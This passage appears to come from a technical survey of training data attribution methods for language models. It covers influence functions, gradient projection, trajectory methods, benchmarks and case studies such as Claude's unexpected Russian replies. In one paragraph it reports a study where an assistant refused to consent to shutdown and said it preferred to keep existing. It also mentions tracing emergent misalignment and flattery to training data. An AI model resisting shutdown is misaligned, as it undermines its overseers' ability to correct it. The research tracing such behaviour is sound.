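Most of the gap arises because the formula treats the query loss as linear in $\theta$, but the loss flattens as $\theta$ approaches 3. The predicted shift of -0.5 in $\theta$ would reduce the loss by only 0.375. But $\theta$ falls by 0.556, because removing the 9 also removes its share of the curvature, which limits how far $\theta$ moves. This larger shift reduces the loss by 0.40.

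The same formula gives +0.10 for a data point of 3, so removing it would slightly increase the query loss. A search for similar data would rank this point first because it matches the query's true value exactly, even though the error is caused by a point that looks nothing like the query.

In this example, the removed point makes up a tenth of the data. In pretraining, a single passage among hundreds of millions has a tiny weight, so this kind of gap matters less. For large networks, the bigger problems are calculating the Hessian and the assumption that training ended at a minimum.

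### Measuring a real error

For the chatbot's false links, $f$ could be the log-probability of one false address. A training example contributed to the error if removing it would lower $f$. As with features, subtracting the log-probability of a good reply to the same prompt may be better.

Some faults, such as flattery, don't correspond to any particular wording. For these, Quirke and colleagues have the model write several replies to the same prompt, and a judge model scores each reply for the unwanted behaviour. They combine the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities into a query gradient for the behaviour, giving positive weight to replies that score above average and negative weight to the others.

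Jaburi, a co-author of *Bergson*, had already used this technique with colleagues in 2025 to trace emergent misalignment to training data. Filtering out the data it identified reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. This is better evidence than the scores alone because the researchers changed the data.

### From statistics to language models

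*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced the method to deep learning. Koh and Liang also used it to trace an error they had planted in a simpler model, a logistic regression classifier that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the four left in the data had returned. The classifier then misjudged many other children.

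The classifier's weights didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of its 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated the influence of every training patient on one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had 30–40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Three had pushed the classifier towards the error and one had pushed it away.

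This was an easy case, because the derivation's assumptions hold for logistic regression and only four patients were relevant. But influence scores can only be computed for examples in the training data, and the fault here was that 20 children had been left out. Someone still had to look at the four children and realise that others were missing.

For a network with $p$ weights, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, or a billion billion for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang used an iterative calculation to avoid writing it out. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) write in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the calculation can take thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

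Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used an approximation called **EK-FAC**, which treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC starts by assuming that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. It can then replace the trillion entries with two tables of a million entries each and a million correction factors. This let the team apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million.

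The approximation doesn't correct the assumption about training. A large network has many equally good minima, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores more narrowly, as estimates of how the finished model would change if it adjusted to the example while keeping its weights and outputs close to their current values. They expect this to miss large reorganisations during training. If a faulty behaviour began with such a reorganisation, the scores could fail to identify the examples that triggered it.

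Computing a gradient for every passage in the pretraining data would also take as much compute as pretraining itself, and a simple implementation would have to repeat this for every query. The team tried searching only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes much less compute, but it excludes any passage that expresses the same idea in different words. The team also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, which let many queries share a single pass through the data. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

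In their best-known result, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were about survival and loneliness, and the top one came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such replies probably come from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. However, a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, and the team computed influence only for pretrained models, so the scores don't measure how much fine-tuning contributed.

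Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) adds that a small fraction of the data usually accounts for most of the influence on a model's output, but that no single passage has much. An engineer looking for one bad document behind an error will therefore often not find one.

### Comparing gradients directly

The gradient method that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and compares the query's gradient with each training example's gradient. If the two point in the same direction, a training step that lowers the loss on the example also lowers the loss on the query. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) saves more time by computing gradients only for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers can train in place of the whole model.

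Leaving out the Hessian can make the scores misleading. In an experiment on handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found that without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the query appeared to help, though many were harmful.

**Projected gradients** are small enough to store and reuse. A random projection multiplies a gradient of billions of numbers by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list. Dot products between the short lists are close to those between the full gradients, so the ranking of examples is approximately preserved. TRAK combines this projection with a correction for curvature in the smaller space, where the curvature matrix is small enough to invert.

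TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, refines this recipe in four steps:

1. It divides each entry of the gradient by the entry's typical size, so that a few weights with habitually large gradients don't dominate.
2. It projects the result down to 65,536 numbers.
3. It applies an approximate curvature correction, which also plays down whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
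4. It rescales every list to the same length.

The stored lists for the whole pretraining dataset contain about 24 trillion numbers, roughly 120,000 times fewer than the full gradients would. Answering a new query requires computing only one gradient and searching the stored lists.

The last step prevents passages with unusually large gradients from ranking near the top for every query, but it also discards the size of each gradient. In the worked example, rescaling would reduce every gradient to +1 or -1, so a harmless data point of 5 would get the same score as the faulty 9. In a model with billions of weights, a gradient's direction carries far more information, but the scores still don't estimate how much the error would change.

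### Following the training run

All these calculations can work from a single saved copy of the model. Other methods use the history of the run. **TracIn** starts from an ordinary training step. A step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the query loss by about

$$-\eta \, \nabla L(\text{query}, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

TracIn adds up such products at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The method treats each training step's effect as permanent, although later steps may undo or amplify it.

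A fuller calculation follows the effect to the end of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for removing $z$ from step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps:

$$\eta_t \, \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1} H_{t+1}) \, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Each bracket describes how one later step changes the shift in the weights caused by the removal. If the curvature in some direction is 2 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies the shift in that direction by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, and about 11% of it remains after ten steps. Where the curvature is negative, the shift grows. The same passage can therefore have a different influence depending on when it appears in training.

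The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. Through these averages, an example continues to affect the weights after the step that used it. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, and its estimates matched the results of retraining more closely in all four of their settings.

**SOURCE** reduces the computation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. **MAGIC**, by Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids such approximations and computes the exact influence function for the run. It starts from the gradient of the behaviour measure at the final weights and goes back through the run one step at a time. At each step it calculates how much each example in that batch contributed, then carries the rest of the derivative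 back to the previous step.

Even an exact influence function only approximates the effect of removing an example. In the worked example, MAGIC would also predict -0.50, because the gap between the predicted and actual effects comes from extending a straight line too far. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must not make the outcome jump around. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes achieve this by starting from the model as it stands after a few hundred steps, but then they can't score the data from those steps.

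For one query, MAGIC takes about 3–5 times as long as training the model. On a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20–100 times as long. However, MAGIC needs another pass for each additional query, while the total time for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant.

An engineer with 35 faulty replies could average them into a single query, but would then not know which training examples affected which reply. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) instead measure a few well-chosen combinations of queries and use the results to estimate each query's scores. They tested this on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

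Long training runs create a numerical problem. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a model with only 86 million parameters over 30,518 training steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as it went back through the run. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$, far more than standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and nearly 45% of the scores were unusable. Capping the derivative produced finite scores, but they were barely better than chance at predicting the results of retraining. The method worked much better over windows of about 100 steps, but it could then score only the examples used in those steps.

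Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual blocks of text were almost unrelated between runs, even when only the random seed changed. Broad patterns, such as which types of data the model was most sensitive to, did carry over. A list of the worst examples for one model may therefore be a poor guide to what to delete before training the next, and it is safer to remove a faulty category of data.

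### Learning from many training runs

The alternative to calculating derivatives is to train many models on random subsets of the data and look for patterns in the results. A **datamodel** is a simple predictor that researchers fit to these results:

$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. Suppose researchers train 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data. If the query loss averages 2.3 for models trained on a certain example and 2.1 for the rest, the example's contribution is about +0.2.

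Datamodels measure what happens when the data changes, and they don't need training to be smooth or to reach a minimum. They can also detect the two pages with the same false address, since some of the subsets leave out both. But Chang and colleagues consider them impractical for pretraining large language models, which is expensive to do even once.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace the retrained models with approximations that take less compute. For each random subset of the training data, they learn a small adjustment to a frozen model's outputs that makes the model better at predicting that subset while changing its other predictions as little as possible. They then apply each adjustment to the query and infer which examples would best explain the results. On pretraining data, this was more than 12 times faster than the strongest competing methods.

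The saving depends on two assumptions. The adjustments must have the same effect as real retraining, although they are made without a retrained model as a reference, and the influence must be concentrated in very few examples. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to score 11.4 million examples, and at that size the mathematical guarantee that Dagli and colleagues cite covers only about 50 influential examples. They found that most of the influence came from a small fraction of the data, but even 0.1% of 11.4 million is 11,400 examples. The method seems better suited to errors with a few clear sources than to habits the model learned from many examples.

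In one case, the language model OLMo-2-7B wrote a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, with the right structure but faulty algebra. STRIDE traced the proof to training examples about the square root and cube root of 3, whose structure the model had apparently copied. This explains the form of the proof better than the mistake. If those training proofs are correct, deleting them might leave the model unable to write any proof, and the error would be better repaired by adding more examples of the algebra.

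### Searching for matching text

**Text matching** needs no access to the model. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of a reply word for word.

Such a search finds similar text rather than the text that caused the error. Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. The researchers measured influence by training a finished model for one step on a retrieved passage and checking how much more probability it gave the fact. By this measure, TrackStar's passages had more influence. Many of them didn't state the fact but strengthened the model's general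 expectations about common names or about what kind of answer fits the question. As models became larger and trained on more text, the passages that influenced them aligned more closely with the passages that state the fact.

Influence also depends on word order, which BM25 ignores. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. BM25 would rank the passage just as highly with those phrases reversed.

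Text matching is still a sensible first step in tracing the chatbot's false links. If the exact address appears in the training data, the model may have memorised the address of a page that has since disappeared. Otherwise, the model must have composed the address itself, and the engineers need another method to find the training examples that led it to do so.

### Costs and model sizes in 2026

Reports of attribution on very large models can be misleading unless they also say how much training data the researchers scored:

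| Work | Method | Model size | Training data scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | EK-FAC | 52 billion | Part of the pretraining data |
| Chang and colleagues | TrackStar | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens of pretraining data |
| Quirke and colleagues | MAGIC | 7 billion, LoRA adapters only | 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data |
| Dagli and colleagues | STRIDE | Up to 1.4 billion in the main pretraining tests, 7 and 32 billion in case studies | Up to 11.4 million examples |

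Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used their software library, *dattri-LLM*, to run EK-FAC and two other methods on a 110-billion-parameter model, the largest model in recent work, with four high-end processors. Each run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues searched about 600,000 times as much text with a much smaller model. The *dattri-LLM* result is progress because it shows that the calculation fits in memory for a model of this size, but searching the model's entire pretraining data would take much more computation.

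Much of the library's speed comes from how it stores gradients. For each token, the gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 of each has nearly 17 million weights, but the two lists contain only 8,192 numbers, and the library can compare gradients without multiplying the lists out. For long sequences, writing out the full gradient sometimes takes less work, so the library estimates the work for both methods and picks the one that needs less.

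Even with a small model of one billion parameters, Kachler and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare gradients for 10,000 training examples. At that rate, the 365 million passages in the Google DeepMind study would take more than a year and a half on the same hardware. They also trained a small network to imitate the gradient rankings, which cut the time to about two minutes, plus four minutes of preparation. However, the network performed much worse on kinds of data it hadn't seen in training, so it could easily miss an unfamiliar fault.

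Quirke and colleagues recommend using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, or stored gradients when there are many queries. A company could reasonably use MAGIC to trace one narrow fault to a short fine-tuning run and TrackStar to search the pretraining data. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pretraining data or intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can usually trace only the behaviours they introduced themselves through fine-tuning.

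## How accurate is training data attribution?

Every training data attribution method produces a ranked list of examples, but looking at the list doesn't reveal whether it is right. Researchers test a method by comparing its list with a reference, which they get in three main ways.

The most direct test of an attribution method is to retrain on random subsets of the training data. Researchers train many models, each on a random half of the data, and predict each model's behaviour by adding up the method's scores for the examples in its half, as in a datamodel. They then rank the halves by predicted behaviour and by measured behaviour. The correlation between the two rankings is the **linear datamodeling score**, which is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The test needs many training runs, and random differences between the runs add noise to the comparison.

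Researchers can also run a test that takes less compute. They teach a model a new fact through chosen documents, then check whether the attribution method ranks those documents near the top. The result is clear, but the test assumes that the documents stating the fact are the ones the model depends on.

Researchers can also delete the top-ranked examples, retrain the model, and measure how much the behaviour changes. This test is closest to what an engineer would do with the list, but it checks the list as a whole rather than the individual scores.

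### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

In tests with planted facts, the word-matching formula BM25 sometimes beats gradient methods and sometimes loses to them. It is hard to tell why, because the tests differ in their training text, questions and tasks all at once. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property of the training data at a time.

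Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on invented facts. One task teaches functions that each return one fixed value, whatever the input. The function names and values are new tokens, so the model can learn which value belongs to which function only from the fine-tuning data. For each function, another language model wrote up to 50 documents of about 140 words each, in styles such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or a set of software tests. The test questions have the form "The output of f2(67) is". No document contains the phrase "the output of" or the inputs used in the questions.

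The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase goes to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap and to "Cedar" otherwise, whatever its other properties. The test question uses a different noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

The benchmark measures recall. If 50 documents teach a function, recall is the fraction of them that appear among the 50 highest-ranked documents. With 50 functions, a random ranking scores 0.02.

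TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Other gradient methods did badly throughout. TrackStar's recall averaged 0.14 and SOURCE's averaged 0.23. The number of functions generally mattered less than the number of documents per function, although EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the researchers doubled the number of functions from 50 to 100, with ten documents each.

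Repetition may not be the only reason for the decline, because models with more documents per function also trained on each document fewer times. All the models trained for about 1,000 steps, so a model with one document per function trained on each document 200 times, while a model with 50 per function did so only four times. Compression also explains much of TRAK's collapse. The standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When a version kept 126,976 numbers, its score fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

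The researchers then added a look-alike for every document on the functions. Each is a single line, such as "The output of g2(14) is v2", that copies the question's wording and ends with the right answer but concerns a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. It is hard to justify ranking the look-alikes above the documents that teach the function, because models trained with the look-alikes answered less accurately on average. In principle, though, the look-alikes could deserve high scores, since they also teach the model to write that answer after that phrase.

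BM25 had an average recall of 1.00 on functions, 0.96 with look-alikes and 1.00 on sorting rules. The benchmark suits BM25 because the function's name appears in both the question and the right documents, and the sorting questions share their property words with the rules. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. An engineer tracing a habit such as flattery would have no such name to search for. Still, most gradient methods failed to pick up the shared words in this benchmark.

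### Why the evidence disappeared

One reason is that a gradient method usually scores a document by averaging over its tokens. A document about a function has about 240 tokens, and only a few of them give the function's value. The rest, such as headings and connecting words, contain little information about the fact, so the average mostly reflects noise.

The training loss adds to the problem. Language models normally train on **cross-entropy**, which is $-\log p$ for a token that the model gave probability $p$. Yu and colleagues compare it with the **negative log-odds**, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradients with respect to any weight $\theta$ are

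$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big(-\log p\big) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

In magnitude, the cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the model has learned a fact well and gives the token that states it a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. For a connecting word with a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8, which is 80 times as large. So the better the model has learned the fact, the less the tokens that state it contribute to the document's score. Saturation causes the same kind of error in feature attribution.

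The repair is to compute gradients from the negative log-odds and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The researchers tried this on the simplest method, which compares gradients directly, in a model trained on 50 documents per function plus look-alikes. Recall was 0.01 at first. It rose to 0.30 with only the top tokens, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The table gives the average recall over different numbers of documents per fact, before and after the repair:

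| Method | Functions | Functions with look-alikes | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient comparison | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK (no scores for single tokens) | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Document length partly explains the trouble with look-alikes. Dividing a score by the number of tokens favours a line of 12 tokens over a document of 240. With the new loss, summing the token scores instead of averaging them was enough to raise the direct comparison result from 0.05 to 0.85. The researchers suspect that TrackStar still fails here because it rescales every gradient to the same magnitude, which can also favour short texts.

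The sorting rules remain difficult. Even after the repair, EK-FAC's recall was 0.87 with five documents per rule but only 0.20 with thirty. The best number of tokens to keep also varies by task, and in a real investigation there are no known answers to tune it with.

The repair also changes what the score means. The influence function's derivation uses the gradient of the loss the model trained on. With a different loss, the ranking may improve, but the score no longer estimates how much the behaviour would change.

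### Stating a fact and teaching it

Yu and colleagues also tested the methods by removing data from an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREx, in which a model with 300 million parameters learns facts from 1.56 million sentences with words blanked out. They chose 50 facts the model had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for those facts and retrained the model, usually eight times.

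| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 8 |
| TRAK, new loss | 40 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 30 |
| EK-FAC, new loss and top tokens | 46 |
| BM25 | 15 |
| Every example that states one of the facts | 9 |

The last row is the most surprising. Removing all 11,522 examples that state one of the 50 facts, according to the benchmark's annotations, did little damage. Removing the repaired EK-FAC list did five times as much damage, even though the list contained only 28% of those examples.

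This is partly because the model learns from many of the top-ranked examples what kind of answer fits a question. Without them, it also lost accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 14 points for EK-FAC. But accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as far, so the list was also specific to those facts.

Chang and colleagues also found that BM25 was better at retrieving text that states a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding text that influences the model's prediction. A company that wants to credit a publisher for a fact needs the text that states it. To remove an error, the company needs the text the model depends on, which a method with high recall for supporting documents may not find.

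### Removing a property from the corpus

Both benchmarks concern fine-tuning. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on pretraining by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They worked in three steps:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and filtered out the sentences that contain it.
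2. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, and kept only the questions that the first answered correctly and the second did not. For these questions, the answer apparently came from the removed sentences.
3. They computed influence scores for the full model and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

For grammar, each question is a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on one sentence in the pair and their influence on the other. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of top-ten sentences that had the property. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its correction factors.

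| Construction | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Direct gradient comparison | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

BM25 scored 100% on the last construction, where words like "himself" reveal the answer. It matched the best influence method on "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two.

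Some of these figures are rough. Only 33 questions about "anymore" and similar words passed the second step, and the researchers trained each model once. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "Which girls ran?" caught only 62% of the sentences it should have, so some of the apparent misses may contain the construction.

Facts were harder to trace, and at best 35% of the top ten were relevant for a model trained on a general corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. That is still far better than chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus. But filtering often failed to remove the knowledge from the model. The researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. Of the 659 facts that the model trained on unfiltered Wikipedia answered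 correctly, the filtered model still got 398 right.

For the facts that did disappear, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Many of the top ten were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues say these fragments rank high because gradients are rescaled to the same length, which gives a single mention in a short text too much weight.

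The experiment also supports comparing good and bad replies when tracing an error. For "himself" and "anymore", ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone found far fewer relevant examples than ranking them by the difference between their influence on the correct and incorrect sentences. For the other constructions and for facts, the choice of method mattered little.

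### Indirect evidence

Many of the apparent misses in the grammar tests looked useful. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" connects a boy with a masculine pronoun, even though it doesn't contain "himself". The study can't show whether such sentences taught the model anything, because the researchers never removed them from the training data.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical constructions in five models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each construction, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences, set aside those that contained the construction, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest. They then retrained the model and tested it on sentence pairs they had not used in the ranking.

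For all 15 constructions in all five models, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. Removing the sentences selected for one construction lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

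This is some of the best evidence that influence scores can identify causes that nobody would find by searching for the error itself. However, the largest losses mostly occurred in constructions the models had never learned well, including one they got right only 31% of the time. Each group also made up 2.5% of the corpus, so the result supports the ranking of groups but provides little evidence about any single sentence.

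### Methods that disagree

A company could also run several methods and check whether they agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks and had each method rank 1,000 training documents.

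Rankings from methods in the same family agreed moderately, but those from different families agreed very little. Some disagreement is unavoidable because most of the 1,000 random documents probably have almost no effect on a given reply, so their order is close to arbitrary. But even on a measure that emphasises the top of each list, only the two embedding methods clearly agreed.

In a simpler test, the researchers checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% consisted of a word-overlap method and an embedding method. Even high accuracy doesn't mean that two methods would identify the same documents as responsible, because the researchers fitted a separate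 prediction rule for each question, and that rule could reverse one method's ranking to match the other's.

The study has no retraining results to compare with, so it doesn't show which family is right. Because the families disagree, it is risky to filter documents with a fast method from one family before running a slow method from another. The fast method may discard the documents the slow one would have picked. A company that wants to blame a supplier's data for its chatbot's false links might also find a method whose results support that claim, so an investigator should choose the method before seeing the results.

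### Doubts about the target itself

Researchers usually judge attribution scores by how closely they match the effect of leaving one example out of training. But there are reasons to doubt that this effect is well defined or worth knowing.

Influence functions assume that a model has reached the minimum of its loss, which language models rarely do, so the scores may be inaccurate. Dai and colleagues, like Grosse and colleagues, respond by making a weaker claim. They interpret a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, and they retrain the model to test whether the sentences matter.

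Another way to answer this objection is to follow the training run, which removes the need for the model to have reached a minimum of the loss. Deng and colleagues tested this by replaying the same run with one example removed from one step. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects reached 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried, compared with 0.48 for a version that ignored the AdamW optimiser. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. The method uses a linear approximation of each step, so its errors grow with step size and add up over the rest of the run. It therefore works well for short fine-tuning runs with small steps, but much less well for long runs with large steps.

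Retraining is also noisy. When Yu and colleagues retrained their FTRACE-TREx model without removing any data, the new models got between 80% and 92% of the 50 facts right, although the original had got them all right. If they had compared against the original model, they would have mistaken this drop for an effect of removing data, so they used the retrained models as the baseline.

Noise between training runs can hide the effect of a single example. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. After $k$ runs with an example and $k$ runs without it, the standard error of the difference is $3\sqrt{2/k}$. If the true effect is 0.1 points, reducing the standard error to half of that takes 7,200 runs of each kind. If removing a large group of examples lowers accuracy by 10 points, one run of each kind is enough.

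Testing large groups of training examples and keeping everything else the same reduces the noise. Dai and colleagues gave each retrained model the same initial weights and data order as the original, and repeated the experiment from five different starting points. Deng and colleagues avoid most of the noise by replaying a single run, but their results apply only to that run.

Finally, the effect of a group can be much larger than the sum of its members' effects, as with two pages that contain the same false address. If a model keeps a fact as long as at least five of the 50 documents that teach it remain, all 50 have a leave-one-out effect of zero. Low recall with many documents per fact may therefore be partly the correct answer to an unhelpful question. (It can't be the whole explanation in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, because the repaired scores found nearly all the documents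 about functions.)

Training models on random halves of the data can reveal when two pages teach the same fact, but not when 50 do. The chance that a random half leaves out all 50 is less than one in a quadrillion, so researchers would practically never see a model that hadn't learned the fact. The best approach so far is to use attribution scores only to choose a group of documents, then remove the whole group and measure the effect. This can confirm that the group matters, but it won't reveal documents that the attribution method ranked too low to include.

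### What a high score entitles an investigator to say

Suppose an engineer traces a false link to the training data, and a forum post ranks first. According to the method, giving that post slightly more weight would make this model slightly more likely to write the link. This is a good reason to read the post and group it with similar ones, but it doesn't show that the post caused the error or that the model would stop making it without the post. On FTRACE-TREx, for example, removing more than 11,000 of the examples that standard TRAK ranked highest lowered performance by only 8 points.

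An engineer can rely more on a method that has passed a test resembling the problem at hand. EK-FAC's success with grammar is encouraging for someone tracing a stylistic habit in a small pretrained model. It is weaker support for tracing a long, faulty argument by a large model, because all the tests in this section with known causes use short answers or sentence pairs, and none uses a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

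The engineer has to retrain the model before claiming that particular posts caused its errors. A sound claim would be that training without these 5,000 posts cuts false links from 3% to 1% on average over several runs, while removing 5,000 randomly chosen similar posts leaves the rate at about 3%. This claim applies only to the posts as a group. A post with a low score may still have contributed, because compression, averaging or forty-nine other posts with the same link could have hidden its effect.

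## How can features and training data be joined in one explanation?

A feature can show what a chatbot computed when it wrote a false URL, and training data can show where it learned to do this. An engineer can connect the two by investigating which training examples led the model to learn the feature. The explanation then has two steps, from the data to the feature and from the feature to the error, and the engineer can test each separately.

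Linking features to training data could also make repairs more precise. Barez and colleagues suggest that data attribution could help developers filter training data so that an unwanted mechanism doesn't form in the next model. Developers would have to know both the mechanism and the data that produces it.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Anthropic described the fault in February 2026 in the model's system card, a document about its behaviour and safety. In one case, a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

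Opus represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka", so that word does not seem to explain the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analysed the case with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The description at "next", several words before "vodka", mentioned Russian, and the one at "sitting" described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian.

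The researchers then examined five conversations in which Opus had switched to five different languages. In each one, the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Opus switched to, long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool was probably not naming languages at random. Opus seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker.

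This suggested a specific mistake in the supervised fine-tuning data. Suppose someone translates the prompt of a Russian conversation into English but leaves the reply in Russian. A model trained on this pair has to predict a Russian reply to an English prompt. It can do this better by picking up faint signs of translation and inferring the original language. With enough such pairs, the model could learn to look for these signs in every English prompt, including untranslated ones. The researchers later found training data with this mistake.

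Large datasets contain many mistakes, so an investigator who searches one after a failure can often find something that looks relevant. This finding is more convincing because the activations led the researchers to suspect an unusual mistake before they found it. But both links in the explanation are still correlations. The researchers don't report suppressing the representation of the user's language to see whether Opus returned to English, or retraining the model without the mispaired examples. They also don't say how many mispaired examples there were, so it is unclear whether those examples account for all of the switching.

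The researchers also guessed at the link from the feature to the data. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to calculate that link instead.

### Concept Influence

An ordinary influence function starts from one bad reply and estimates which training examples made it more likely, but a reply contains much more than the fault. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market. The reply also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. When the researchers grouped the most influential training examples by topic, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

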